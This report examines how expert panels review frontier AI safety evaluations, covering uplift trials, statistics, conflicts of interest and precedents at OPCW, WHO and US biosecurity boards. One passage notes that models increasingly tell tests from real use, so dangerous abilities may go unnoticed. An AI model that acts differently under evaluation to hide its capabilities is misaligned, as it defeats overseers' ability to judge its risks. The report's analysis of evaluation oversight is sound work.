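# Expert panels that advise on frontier AI safety evaluations: composition, sources of expertise and conflicts of interest

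## What outside experts are asked to judge in an AI safety evaluation

Expert panels on frontier AI safety are groups of outside specialists who help public bodies decide how far to trust safety evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests or studies whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully, or has adequate safeguards. AI companies run many of these evaluations themselves and invite outside testers to run others. The companies publish results in model reports, or system cards, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as the public record of a developer's safety testing for a new model.

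A review body, which may be a regulator, institute or other organisation, judges whether the tests support the company's conclusions. It may need a virologist one month and a specialist in computer intrusion the next, and keeping all of them on staff would be expensive. So it may appoint an advisory panel of outside experts and keep the decision for itself. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that governments commissioned in 2023, has a panel of this kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's members as nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations who give only technical feedback, while the chair is responsible for the text. The European Union's scientific panel on AI deals more directly with individual models.

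Many of the hardest evaluations concern dual-use fields, such as virology and nuclear technology, whose knowledge or products can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

### Running an evaluation and reviewing one

Evaluators choose the tasks, get access to the model, give it the tasks and score its answers. Reviewers read the record of that work and judge how far to rely on it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, acted as an evaluator when it examined OpenAI's Astra model before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four of the five business days OpenAI had agreed to, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time. A reviewer of that evaluation might never use the model, but would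 want to know which tests SecureBio dropped.

People in the industry often call both activities "third-party assessment". The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, lists three uses for outsiders in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments 2* (2025), only some of which are review: confirming a company's claims, adding independent methods and supplying missing expertise.

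Reviewers also depend on what the testers wrote down. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, and say that a model report that misses any of them gives too little information for independent scrutiny. A badly flawed test can still meet all 28, provided that readers can see the flaws. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), is similarly meant to let others assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

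### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer starts by asking who would do the harm, by what route, and which of the model's abilities would help them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published before February 2025 under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, describes this work. The institute's evaluators map pathways to harm and build tests around them. Testing the harmful act itself would often be dangerous, so they substitute a safer task and need domain experts to confirm that the substitute is fair. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends that testers consider marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to what a web search already offers.

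Experts are then asked to judge elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Testers reword prompts, add software tools, train the model further on the task, or ask for a version that does not refuse requests. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The AI Security Institute conceded that it was far from being able to claim that it could draw out as much as a motivated attacker might. The problem has since grown. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises that possibility for a dip in the results of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

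A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim it measures. It can give the same score every time and still lack construct validity, because it may leave out most of the ability in question. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI models, and found recurring faults that weaken the claims built on them. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which summarises the review.

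Two biology trials show how much the choice of task matters. Both measured uplift, the improvement in what people can do when AI is added to their ordinary tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems solved on a screen. Those with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices over eight weeks in a laboratory, on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The two figures measure different things, and newer models have overtaken the ones in both trials. Still, a panel that saw only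 one of these results would form a very different view depending on which one it saw.

Last, experts judge whether the result supports the conclusion about risk. McCaslin and colleagues want testers to say beforehand which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and to say which evidence would have changed their minds. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but passing it shows little. Some developers go further and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers can then challenge each step of the argument.

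### An invented example: novices and a virus

In an invented example, a company recruits 30 of its office staff who have no laboratory training. Half get its new model and web search, half get only web search, and each person has two days to write a plan for growing a harmless virus. Four of the 15 with the model produce a workable plan, as do three of the 15 without it. The company reports that its model gives novices little help with biological weapons.

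A virologist would check whether the task includes the step at which real attempts fail, since growing a harmless virus may skip it. If the task is so easy that both the LLM group and the control group succeed, or so hard that both fail, the company can report "little help". Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed also found on-paper tasks highly dubious as proxies for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a real laboratory, but left out getting the materials and setting up the facility. The LLM group in that trial was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, although it did no better at finishing the core sequence. A virologist would read the failed attempts one by one, while a panel without one could rely on the pass rate and miss that kind of progress.

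The machine-learning engineer asks which version of the model the volunteers used. If it was the public version, with its refusals switched on, the trial measured the safeguards as much as the model, and an attacker who got round them wouldn't meet the same refusals. The engineer would also want the conversation logs, to see whether people sent photographs or gave up after one bad answer. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, yet 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. That may not have mattered, since neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells. But Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting, which suggests that novices leave a good deal of the models' ability unused. Without an engineer, the panel may conclude that a model can't do a task when it has only refused or been asked badly.

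The statistician's concern is that the trial had only 30 people. The gap between four and three successes is about 7 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 24 points worse with the model to 37 points better. If the model had truly doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial of this size would have detected it about one time in five at best. An 80% chance of detecting it would take around 80 people in each group. Some real trials have been this small or smaller. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes studies with 8, 10 and 30 participants. Even a large trial can have a low chance of detecting an effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, saw far lower ones, and later calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting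 a doubling of the odds. Their pooled estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is too wide to rule out an effect.

The statistician would also ask whether colleagues in the two groups discussed the study with each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such spillovers, and secret use of AI by the control group, among the threats to causal claims. The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, to guard against false positives. When the claim is "no uplift", however, the more serious error is missing a real effect, which a stricter threshold makes more likely at a given sample size. A reviewer would do better to look at the interval estimate of the effect, which the guidelines also require.

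*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should richly describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators do not yet need a single go/no-go answer. Such description is useful, but some companies already make decisions close to go/no-go based on testing. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

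Finally, a security specialist would ask why the company tested only novices working alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of actor. Lone individuals gain information but still struggle with the physical work, organised groups can pool skills, and insiders can get past checks that stop outsiders. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain could matter more in their hands. The company's result doesn't show how much the model would help the other three kinds of actor. Office staff working for two days are also a poor substitute for an attacker prepared to spend a year. If nobody on the panel understands attackers, the panel may clear a model that was tested against the wrong kind.

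Resolving one of these objections does not resolve the others. Recruiting 160 volunteers would satisfy the statistician, but it would not help if the model was refusing half the questions.

### How to compose a panel

No panel has room for every specialist, and the right ones change with the topic. Topic-specific membership means choosing experts to match the subject of each review, such as a virologist when a virus is at issue. It gives whoever chooses the experts some power over the outcome. Rotation means replacing members at set intervals. It brings in current knowledge, which matters in a field where a two-year-old skill may be out of date, and it keeps a few people from controlling the panel's opinion. However, members leave about when they have learned to spot what a model report omits. Regional diversity means spreading seats across parts of the world. It can bring in knowledge of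 local languages and threats, and it gives more countries a say in the panel's judgements and so more reason to accept them. It also shrinks the pool of candidates for each seat, which is a bigger problem when few people anywhere have the skill.

A panel can be a standing board, a roster or a temporary working group. A standing board has fixed members who meet regularly. It is ready when a case arrives and builds up experience, but its membership reflects the problems its founders expected. A roster is a list of approved experts from which the review body draws a small group for each case. It offers a wide range of expertise at low cost, but people who meet only once may apply uneven standards. A standing panel can also set up a temporary working group for one topic and a fixed period, usually with added specialists. The group can study its topic in depth but takes time to assemble. Any of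 these may appoint a rapporteur, who leads one task and drafts its text, so the choice of rapporteur matters more than the choice of an ordinary member.

A policy head at the research group Palisade told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A review body that began recruiting a working group on the day of notice could spend that whole period recruiting. Approving a roster and checking members for conflicts of interest in advance would avoid most of that delay.

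### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that could bias an expert's judgement or reasonably appear to. The main kinds are these:

| Tie | How it could bend a review |
|---|---|
| Employment, present or past | The expert judges the work of colleagues, or work she helped to build |
| Shares | A harsh finding could cost the expert money |
| Contracts and grants | The expert's firm or laboratory may want the next one |
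| Hoped-for jobs | The expert may not want to offend a future employer |
| Published commitments | An expert who has called such models safe, or dangerous, has a reputation to defend |
| National loyalty | The expert may go easy on a home company or hard on a foreign one |

Several of these ties already exist among evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside an AI company with continuing access to assess its safety work. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, NPR reported. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but discloses that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also discloses a shared building and close personal relationships with company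 staff, which don't fit neatly into any of the rows above. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own body. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but the board authorised publication.

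Ties like these are hard to avoid when so much of the expertise is inside the companies. The same shortage of outside experts is a problem for proposals to create independent verification organisations, which a government would license or designate to check AI systems or developers against set criteria.

A review body has a few basic ways to respond to an expert's conflict of interest. Exclusion keeps the expert off the panel, sometimes only for a cooling-off period, the time that must pass after leaving a company before an expert may review its work. This removes the conflict most fully but also loses the most knowledge. Under recusal, the expert withdraws from one matter and stays for the rest, which works if another panel member knows the subject. Disclosure relies on a declaration of interests, the expert's written statement of relevant ties. It lets others discount the advice but doesn't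 remove any bias. The body can also keep the expert as a non-voting specialist, who may supply knowledge but may not draft conclusions or vote. This keeps the expertise, but the specialist can still steer the panel by choosing which facts it hears.

Much of the evidence on how expert panels work comes from chemical, biological, nuclear and medical panels, which have longer records than any AI panel. Written rules show what a panel's founders intended, and case histories, membership records and reports of actual reviews show what the panel did. Counts and surveys help show where the available experts are. Statistical studies and experiments come closest to showing whether an expert's ties to an interested party change their judgement.

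## The written rules of expert panels in chemical, biological and nuclear fields

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, provides for a board of independent scientists to advise the people who run the treaty. Member countries adopted the board's rules in 1997 and amended them in 2004. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, printed them with the rules of procedure in a 2011 booklet, *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board*. They fill seven pages and cover most of the choices that an AI review body would face.

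The board has 25 members. The OPCW's Director-General appoints them from names that governments put forward, but members serve as individuals, not as delegates. They may serve up to two consecutive three-year terms. They may come from universities, research institutions, chemical companies, and defence and military organisations. The founders evidently thought that people who worked in the chemical industry had useful knowledge, and they relied on the conflict rule to deal with any resulting bias.

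When a subject needs more depth than the board has, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group with a written mandate that covers one issue and sets a deadline. A board member chairs the group, and the Director-General can add outside experts from governments' lists or the board's suggestions. Hotchkiss and Clapham, who work for the OPCW, say these groups often run for two years. The board comments on the group's report but must attach it unmodified to its own annual report, so generalists on the board can disagree with the specialists but can't edit their report.

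OPCW panel members get at least 30 days' notice of a board meeting, except in an emergency, and at least 15 days' notice of a working group meeting. An AI panel that copied these ordinary notice periods would usually meet after the model was public, since outside evaluators often get two weeks or less with a model before its release.

### Why terms should end in different years

Staggered terms end in different years, so only some members leave at once. If all 12 members of a board with three-year terms leave together, the next board starts with nobody who has handled a case. If four leave each year instead, eight members always have at least a year's experience, and they can tell the newcomers which arguments failed last time and what the staff tend to leave out of their briefings. Staggering also makes the board slower to change. If it needs six specialists in a new subject, it has to wait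 for two rounds of departures or find another way to bring them in.

The US government has a biosecurity board, which advises on biological research that others could misuse and is best known for a dispute over influenza papers in 2011–12. Its charter, which NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* reproduces, gives members "overlapping terms of up to four years" and lets them stay on until a successor arrives. (NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.)

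No OPCW rule prevents 15 of the board's 25 terms from ending together, but in practice members leave at different times. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) records that five people joined in January 2024 and four were due to leave at the end of that year. A year later, four joined and seven were about to leave, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). Seven is within the expected range, since about four members would leave in an average year if everyone served the full six years, and about eight if everyone served only three.

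### Rosters, and why they suit emergencies

At the World Health Organization (WHO), by contrast, the Director-General appoints a large "expert advisory panel" for a subject, in effect a roster, and draws a small committee from it to suit each meeting's agenda. WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* explain that a small group is cheaper and more efficient, but can't cover every branch of a subject or the experience of every part of the world.

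An appointment to the roster lasts up to four years. The Director-General may renew it for up to four years at a time, with no stated limit on the number of renewals. Membership of a committee lasts only as long as its meeting, according to WHO's manual, and the next meeting on the same subject may have different people. Knowledge of past cases therefore depends on the roster and WHO's own staff. WHO staff send the agenda in advance to experts on the roster who know the subject but are not attending, and may invite them to contribute in writing.

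The International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs how countries report and respond to outbreaks, have a separate roster of experts for disease emergencies. The roster covers all the relevant fields, and WHO's *IHR Expert Roster* states that the Director-General appoints one member at each country's request. When an outbreak may be an international emergency, the Director-General picks a committee from this roster or from WHO's other panels. According to WHO's *IHR Emergency Committee*, the committee advises on whether to declare an emergency and, if the Director-General declares one, meets every three months to review it. WHO's *Emergencies: International Health Regulations and Emergency Committees* states that people from outside the lists can join as technical advisers but not as members.

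A roster suits emergencies because WHO does the slow work of finding experts, consulting their governments and appointing them before an emergency begins. It chooses the committee after an outbreak starts, so it doesn't have to guess whether the next outbreak will be influenza or cholera.

However, a roster goes out of date unless somebody maintains it, and an advance check for conflicts of interest can only be general. An AI review body could approve 50 experts in January and still need to check in June which of them have ties to the company whose model has just arrived for review. That second check has to fit into the short time before the model's release.

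WHO has a dedicated group, the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, to review research with live smallpox virus. A fixed group makes sense for this risk because it is narrow and permanent.

### Seats by region

The OPCW's Director-General must consult governments so that the board has both a "comprehensive spread" of expertise and "a fair distribution of appointments from the regions". There are no quotas, but with only 25 seats, appointing members to meet one aim can leave less room to meet the other.

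Suppose that 40 people in the world can judge a certain kind of test, and 36 of them live in two of the world's five regions. A panel with one seat per region has only four candidates for the other three seats. If two of the four are busy and one works for the company under review, the panel will have to take people who know less. Nomination by governments narrows the choice further, because a government may be unwilling to nominate its country's best candidate.

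The OPCW's working groups ease both restrictions. The regional rule applies to the board but not to its groups, and board members can suggest experts whom no government has nominated. The only geographical limit on group members is that they must be citizens of a country that has joined the treaty. The regionally balanced board then reviews what the specialists wrote. This seems a sensible division of labour, but if the specialists come mainly from a few rich countries, the other regions comment on a draft instead of shaping it.

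Under WHO's rules, the consultants and temporary advisers who assist a committee must, as far as possible, come from countries with no member on it. These extra experts widen the regional spread, which helps when the committee needs knowledge of local conditions but would help less when it needs a skill that only three or four countries have.

Rotation also spreads the seats among more countries over time. According to the OPCW's *Science Advice Diplomacy and Communication* (2019), the members of its board and groups came from 44 countries between 1998 and 2019. That is many more countries than 25 seats could represent at once, but most of the treaty's 193 members had no national on the board or in its groups during that period.

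### Industry members and conflicts of interest

Several of these bodies want industry knowledge and accept the ties that come with it. The clearest case is the US National Biodefense Science Board, which advises on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as natural epidemics. According to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), a US health agency, the board has 13 voting members. Four represent the drug, biotechnology and medical device industries, and four represent universities. The other five include a practising health professional, a member of a consumers' organisation, a specialist in children's health and a local or state health official. All 13 must disclose their finances for an ethics check.

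A fixed minority of seats lets industry members speak but doesn't give them enough votes to win alone. It also makes their interest plain, because the four industry members openly represent industry, whereas an OPCW member from a chemical company sits as an independent individual. But someone appointed to represent an industry has less reason to say anything the industry would dislike. The US Commerce Department's technical advisory committees on export controls also include industry members, who advise on rules that companies like their own must follow.

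The OPCW's conflict rule depends on disclosure. Members must immediately tell the Director-General of any activity that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it, and must also report what they know of other members' activities. The Director-General then informs the rest of the board and, if appropriate, asks the member either to stop the activity or to withdraw from all of the board's work. The rule doesn't mention recusal from a single matter. This is a serious gap for a panel that includes company employees, because it leaves the Director-General few options between ignoring a modest conflict and making one of those two requests. The US biosecurity board's charter does allow recusal from a single issue, and excludes recused members from the quorum count.

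How a panel reaches its conclusions affects which conflict-of-interest rules make sense. WHO committees may not vote on scientific questions, and members who disagree set out their reasons in the report. The OPCW board works by consensus and records minority views. In groups like these, a conflicted expert influences the conclusions through discussion and drafting, so for a non-voting specialist the bar on drafting would matter much more than the bar on voting.

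Travel funding can create further ties. Under the amended version of OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), the decision that set up the board, the organisation pays for members' travel to one meeting a year, and any other meetings must cost it nothing. Somebody else has to pay for those, so the code of conduct requires members to declare each year who funded their attendance. Governments sometimes help, and the board's 2025 report thanks Mexico and the Philippines for gifts to its trust fund. If an AI review body limits its travel funding, its experts' employers may pay instead, and some of those employers could be AI companies.

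These panels also handle secrets differently. OPCW members meet in private and sign individual secrecy agreements, and only staff with specific clearance may support meetings that deal with confidential material. The US biosecurity board meets in public unless the health secretary closes a meeting. HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012) required members to hold a security clearance of Secret or higher, but the 2024 charter does not. Dropping the requirement widens the choice of experts but makes it harder to show the board sensitive evidence. An AI panel would face the same problem with unpublished model details and with test results that could help an attacker.

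### Who gets the advice, and who has to answer it

The OPCW board reports to the Director-General, who appointed it and is not required to reply to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar arrangement for nuclear inspections, in which the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation advises the agency's Director General. The US biosecurity board advises the health secretary, the head of NIH and other departments, and its charter doesn't require any of them to respond.

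WHO comes closest to having a duty to respond to its expert committees' advice. Its Director-General must report on each committee meeting to the Executive Board, a committee of member countries. The report must include the expert committee's recommendations and the Director-General's view of what to do about them, and the Board must consider the report and comment on it. WHO can still ignore good advice, but the countries on the Board will have seen that advice.

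Under the same regulations, nobody may change a report without the committee's consent, but before its release the Director-General may point out to the chairman any statement that could harm WHO or a member country. The chairman can then delete the statement, "with or without communicating with members of the expert committee". The OPCW's rule that working group reports go forward unmodified is a better model for AI reviews, because a company or a government may well object to a finding.

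Control of the agenda also matters. At the OPCW, the board's chair drafts the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, who can add items, and the board can revise it. At the US biosecurity board, an NIH employee approves every meeting and agenda, attends the meetings, and can adjourn them when that is in the public interest. NIH funds much of the research whose oversight the board discusses. A similar arrangement for AI would look odd, because it would let a ministry that pays for a model decide when the model's reviewers may meet.

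The rules that OPCW, WHO, NIH and ASPR publish compare as follows:

| | OPCW board | WHO panels and committees | WHO emergency roster | US biosecurity board | US biodefense board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 25 | Director-General decides for each committee | No fixed size | Up to 25 voting members | 13 voting members |
| Term and renewal | 3 years; at most two terms in a row | Up to 4 years on the panel, with no cap on renewals; one meeting on a committee | As for WHO panels | Up to 4 years, overlapping; no stated cap on renewal | 3 years |
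| Who appoints | Director-General, from governments' nominees | Director-General, after consulting national authorities | Director-General, including one expert at each country's request | US health secretary | US health secretary |
| Regional rule | Fair distribution among regions | Equitable geographical representation | Broadest possible geographical representation | None | None |
| Adding specialists | Temporary working groups | Selection by agenda; sub-committees; advisers | Technical advisers who are not members | Subcommittees; consultants without a vote | Working groups |
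| Conflict rule | Disclose; stop the activity or leave the board's work | Disclose; take no outside instructions | As for WHO panels | Recusal on single issues | Financial disclosure and ethics check |
| Who receives the advice | Director-General | Director-General, then the Executive Board | Director-General | Health secretary, NIH head and other departments | Health secretary or ASPR, and committees of Congress |
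| Reply owed | No | Director-General must report on follow-up to the Executive Board | No reply duty specific to the roster | No | None in the call for members |

Specialists who visit for a few days or weeks can't replace staff who know the subject. In 2024 the OPCW board advised the organisation to employ or borrow experts in fields such as AI and synthetic biology, and also recommended a temporary working group on AI. A year later it asked for more staff with knowledge of emerging technologies. A body that reviews AI safety tests likewise needs staff who can interpret the results before an advisory panel checks their interpretation.

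### Whether the rules still hold in 2026

Written rules record what a panel's founders intended, but the panel can drift far from them even if the rules stay the same. The OPCW and WHO rules appear to be still in force. The OPCW board met in April 2025, with new members arriving and two working groups under way. In July 2026, WHO's online manual still referred to the "existing Regulations", and its section on appointments still limited each renewal to four years. WHO's description of its emergency roster may not reflect every change that governments made to the International Health Regulations in 2024.

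Even at WHO, though, lasting rules don't guarantee a panel on any given subject. The Director-General can close a panel at will and closed several in 2021. WHO's *Report on meetings of expert committees and study groups* (2021) lists the panels on nutrition, schistosomiasis and health science policy among those that closed.

The US biosecurity board is in much worse shape. A federal statute requires it to exist (PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §283r*), but its charter took effect on 7 April 2024 and lasts two years unless the government renews it. In September 2026, NIH's website still carried that charter, with no sign of a renewal. The site listed five voting members, three of whom are enough to hold a meeting. The board may have 25, and its charter names 21 possible fields of expertise beyond the main ones. Under the charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year, but the last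 listed meeting was in November 2024. The charter also budgets for only a fifth of one employee's time to support the board.

The board's current task includes advising on how to evaluate whether AI models can help with dual-use biology. That task is based on a 2024 policy for risky biological research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the government replaced that policy in July 2026, and the new one sends some proposed experiments to a separate independent review body. Someone who read only the statute and the charter would think the United States had a well-staffed board working on the question.

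The biodefense board, by contrast, is recruiting, with applications due between 22 October and 22 November 2026.

Staggered terms can also fail if whoever appoints the members can dismiss them. The US National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress on science policy, isn't a dual-use panel, but it has standard staggered terms. Its members serve six years and only a third of them leave at a time, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the whole board. The year before, it had removed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee, as Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports.

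A rule on dismissal would help to protect the institutional memory that staggered terms are meant to preserve. WHO's Director-General may end an expert's appointment whenever the organisation's interests require it, but must report this to the Executive Board. The OPCW's Director-General needs just cause, such as a breach of confidentiality, and must give the whole advisory board the reasons in writing.

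## Case histories of expert panels in dual-use fields

Case histories can show who came to a panel's meetings, whose evidence the members heard and what became of their advice, which written rules can't. The four here come from chemistry, virology, nuclear power and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Four cases are too few to generalize from, and nobody can rerun them with a different panel, so any effect of rotation, topic-specific membership or regional balance has to be inferred from meeting summaries, votes and letters.

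### The OPCW's working group on AI

In April 2024 the OPCW's Director-General met ten experts to discuss what AI meant for the ban on chemical weapons. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental consortium on AI and existential risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture among those who took part. Three months later the Director-General announced a temporary working group on AI, which worked through 2025 and published its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. The group advised on how AI could help people make chemical weapons and how the OPCW's staff could use AI. It didn't evaluate any AI model, so it is a better precedent for finding AI experts than for reviewing a safety evaluation.

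Hotchkiss and Mousannif's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* describes a 15-member OPCW group, with three members from the organisation's scientific board and 12 from outside the board. Eight members worked at universities and two at military institutions. Three worked at companies: Google DeepMind, Accenture, and Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning how to synthesise chemicals. Of the other two, one came from CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that organises chemical data, and one from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair.

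The OPCW counts 14 countries among the 15 members, but their listed employers are in only 12. The OPCW probably counted nationalities, since its slides describe the Google DeepMind member, who works in Britain, as Australian. Nine members worked in western Europe or North America, three in Asia, two in Africa, one in Latin America and none in eastern Europe. A review body that wants regional balance has to decide whether to count citizenship or workplace. Citizenship matters more to governments that want a seat, but workplace is a better guide to what members know and who pays them.

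The chair and vice-chair split the work among four subgroups, as earlier OPCW groups had done. OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) names their leads, one of whom changed before the next meeting:

| Subject | Lead and employer | A recommendation on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and automating chemical synthesis | Michael Kuiper, Google DeepMind | List the companies that offer AI tools for planning synthesis, and make them aware of the risks |
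| Data quality and protection | Molly Strausbaugh, CAS; then Roy Forbes, University of the Witwatersrand | Use AI, with human checks, to process the declarations that countries file |
| Predicting chemical properties and combining sensor data | Keunhong Jeong, Korea Military Academy | Evaluate AI models that detect and identify chemicals |
| Simulation and training | Günter Povoden, Austrian armed forces | Train inspectors with AI-supported virtual reality |

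#### How the group heard company experts

The OPCW involved people from companies without any separate arrangement. They joined the group as full members, led a subgroup, helped with drafting and gave talks. Six of the 14 invited speakers worked for companies, including all three at the first meeting. Three of the 14 had the same employer as a member of the group. This is unsurprising because the board's secretary had encouraged members to suggest speakers.

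The group gained inside knowledge this way. In April 2025 Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind explained how her team looks for dangerous abilities in its models and tries to block misuse, and members then discussed whether current evaluations can identify new threats. In June Ning Xia of Chemical.AI told them that his company's software could produce ten synthesis routes for the nerve agents sarin and VX in 30 seconds. A panel with no company links might have learned this much later, although the figure is also good advertising for the software.

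The difficulty is that Kuiper's subgroup assessed how easily people could misuse synthesis-planning tools while working alongside people whose employers made such tools or supplied data for them. Its conclusions were fairly reassuring. OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) reports the subgroup's view that publicly available tools mostly point to routes already in the scientific literature, and that checking a new route still takes deep expertise. In September the subgroup added that cost, safety and scale limit the immediate risk from automated laboratories.

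These conclusions may well be right. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist in the group, was more sceptical of the technology than the companies were and thought truly predictive chemical models were decades away. But Bartosz Grzybowski, an academic on the OPCW's board, described an algorithm that took 15 minutes to find every way of making the opioid fentanyl. The routes involved about 350 chemicals, of which the United States regulates only 13.

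The final report gives readers little information for judging whether members' ties influenced the group's advice. Its six annexes cover matters such as members' employers and the group's own use of AI, but none lists members' interests, which members disclose to the Director-General under the board's rules. According to the annex on AI, the group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to combine members' contributions into draft text. That was harmless here, but a panel reviewing a model from Anthropic or one of its rivals would have to declare its choice of drafting software as another tie.

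#### The Shanghai meeting and the recommendations

The group held three full meetings, two in the Netherlands and one in Shanghai in June 2025. The Shanghai host was an AI centre for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Tongning Wu, a member of the group who belonged to both host organisations, gave the opening talk and said that Chinese models were catching up with the best in the world on basic abilities. Twelve of the 15 members attended, and the three who didn't were all university researchers working in Britain or Canada.

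The location seems to have affected whom the group heard. The three outside speakers in April all worked in Europe, while the five in Shanghai came from institutions in Morocco, China, Singapore, South Korea and Poland. Wu named embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, as one of four main areas of Chinese development, and Bin Fang of a Beijing university gave a talk on it. These talks may have influenced the final recommendation that the OPCW use AI models in training for embodied intelligence.

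The recommendations on poorer countries can also be traced to Forbes. He told the Shanghai meeting about the lack of computing and research equipment in sub-Saharan Africa, and he led the subgroup whose chapter covers building AI skills in member countries. The final list includes a training programme for poorer countries and a scheme to pair countries that are advanced in AI with less advanced ones. A group drawn entirely from rich countries might have made the same proposals, since the OPCW has long run training of this kind, but it would have had less reason to devote space to them in its report.

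The group settled its recommendations in September 2025, at a meeting the chair couldn't attend. Each subgroup lead presented a draft on the last day. Members asked questions and agreed to go ahead with the drafts, leaving duplicates and conflicting wording for later, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The chair, vice-chair and four leads were to write the final report in December and then send it to the other members. Two of those six people worked for companies. The leads were in effect rapporteurs, and choosing them was probably the most important decision about membership the group made after its appointment.

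The choice of speakers also influenced the recommendations. At the September meeting, Paul Schneeweiss of the International Atomic Energy Agency described how his agency uses AI to digitise reports and runs a secure chatbot for its staff. The data subgroup found his talk particularly relevant and used the principles behind it to form its recommendations. The final report recommends a system for digitising declarations and a secure chatbot.

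In April and again in June, Jeong's subgroup suggested a permanent AI unit under the scientific board, but the final report recommends only continued monitoring through staff assessments, expert meetings, focus groups of the board or some combination of these. The meeting summaries include no reason for the change. The group had agreed to aim for consensus on everything it produced, and a consensus text may not show which members gave way.

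The report makes 16 recommendations, most of them about what the OPCW should build, buy or learn. One is that it should hire data scientists and software engineers. Another is for a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of queries on platforms for planning synthesis.

On 10 March 2026 the Director-General told the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member countries, that the report was already on the website but that the scientific board still had to formally adopt it before he could endorse it. He called it relevant and up to date (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The board's next session was due in May.

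Governments were divided on how fast to act on the recommendations. *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (2026) welcomed the report and the OPCW's creation of a post for an AI adviser, and looked forward to concrete steps. *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW* (2026) only took note of the recommendations. India's delegation wanted member countries to discuss them first, including their cost and their effects on human oversight and data security.

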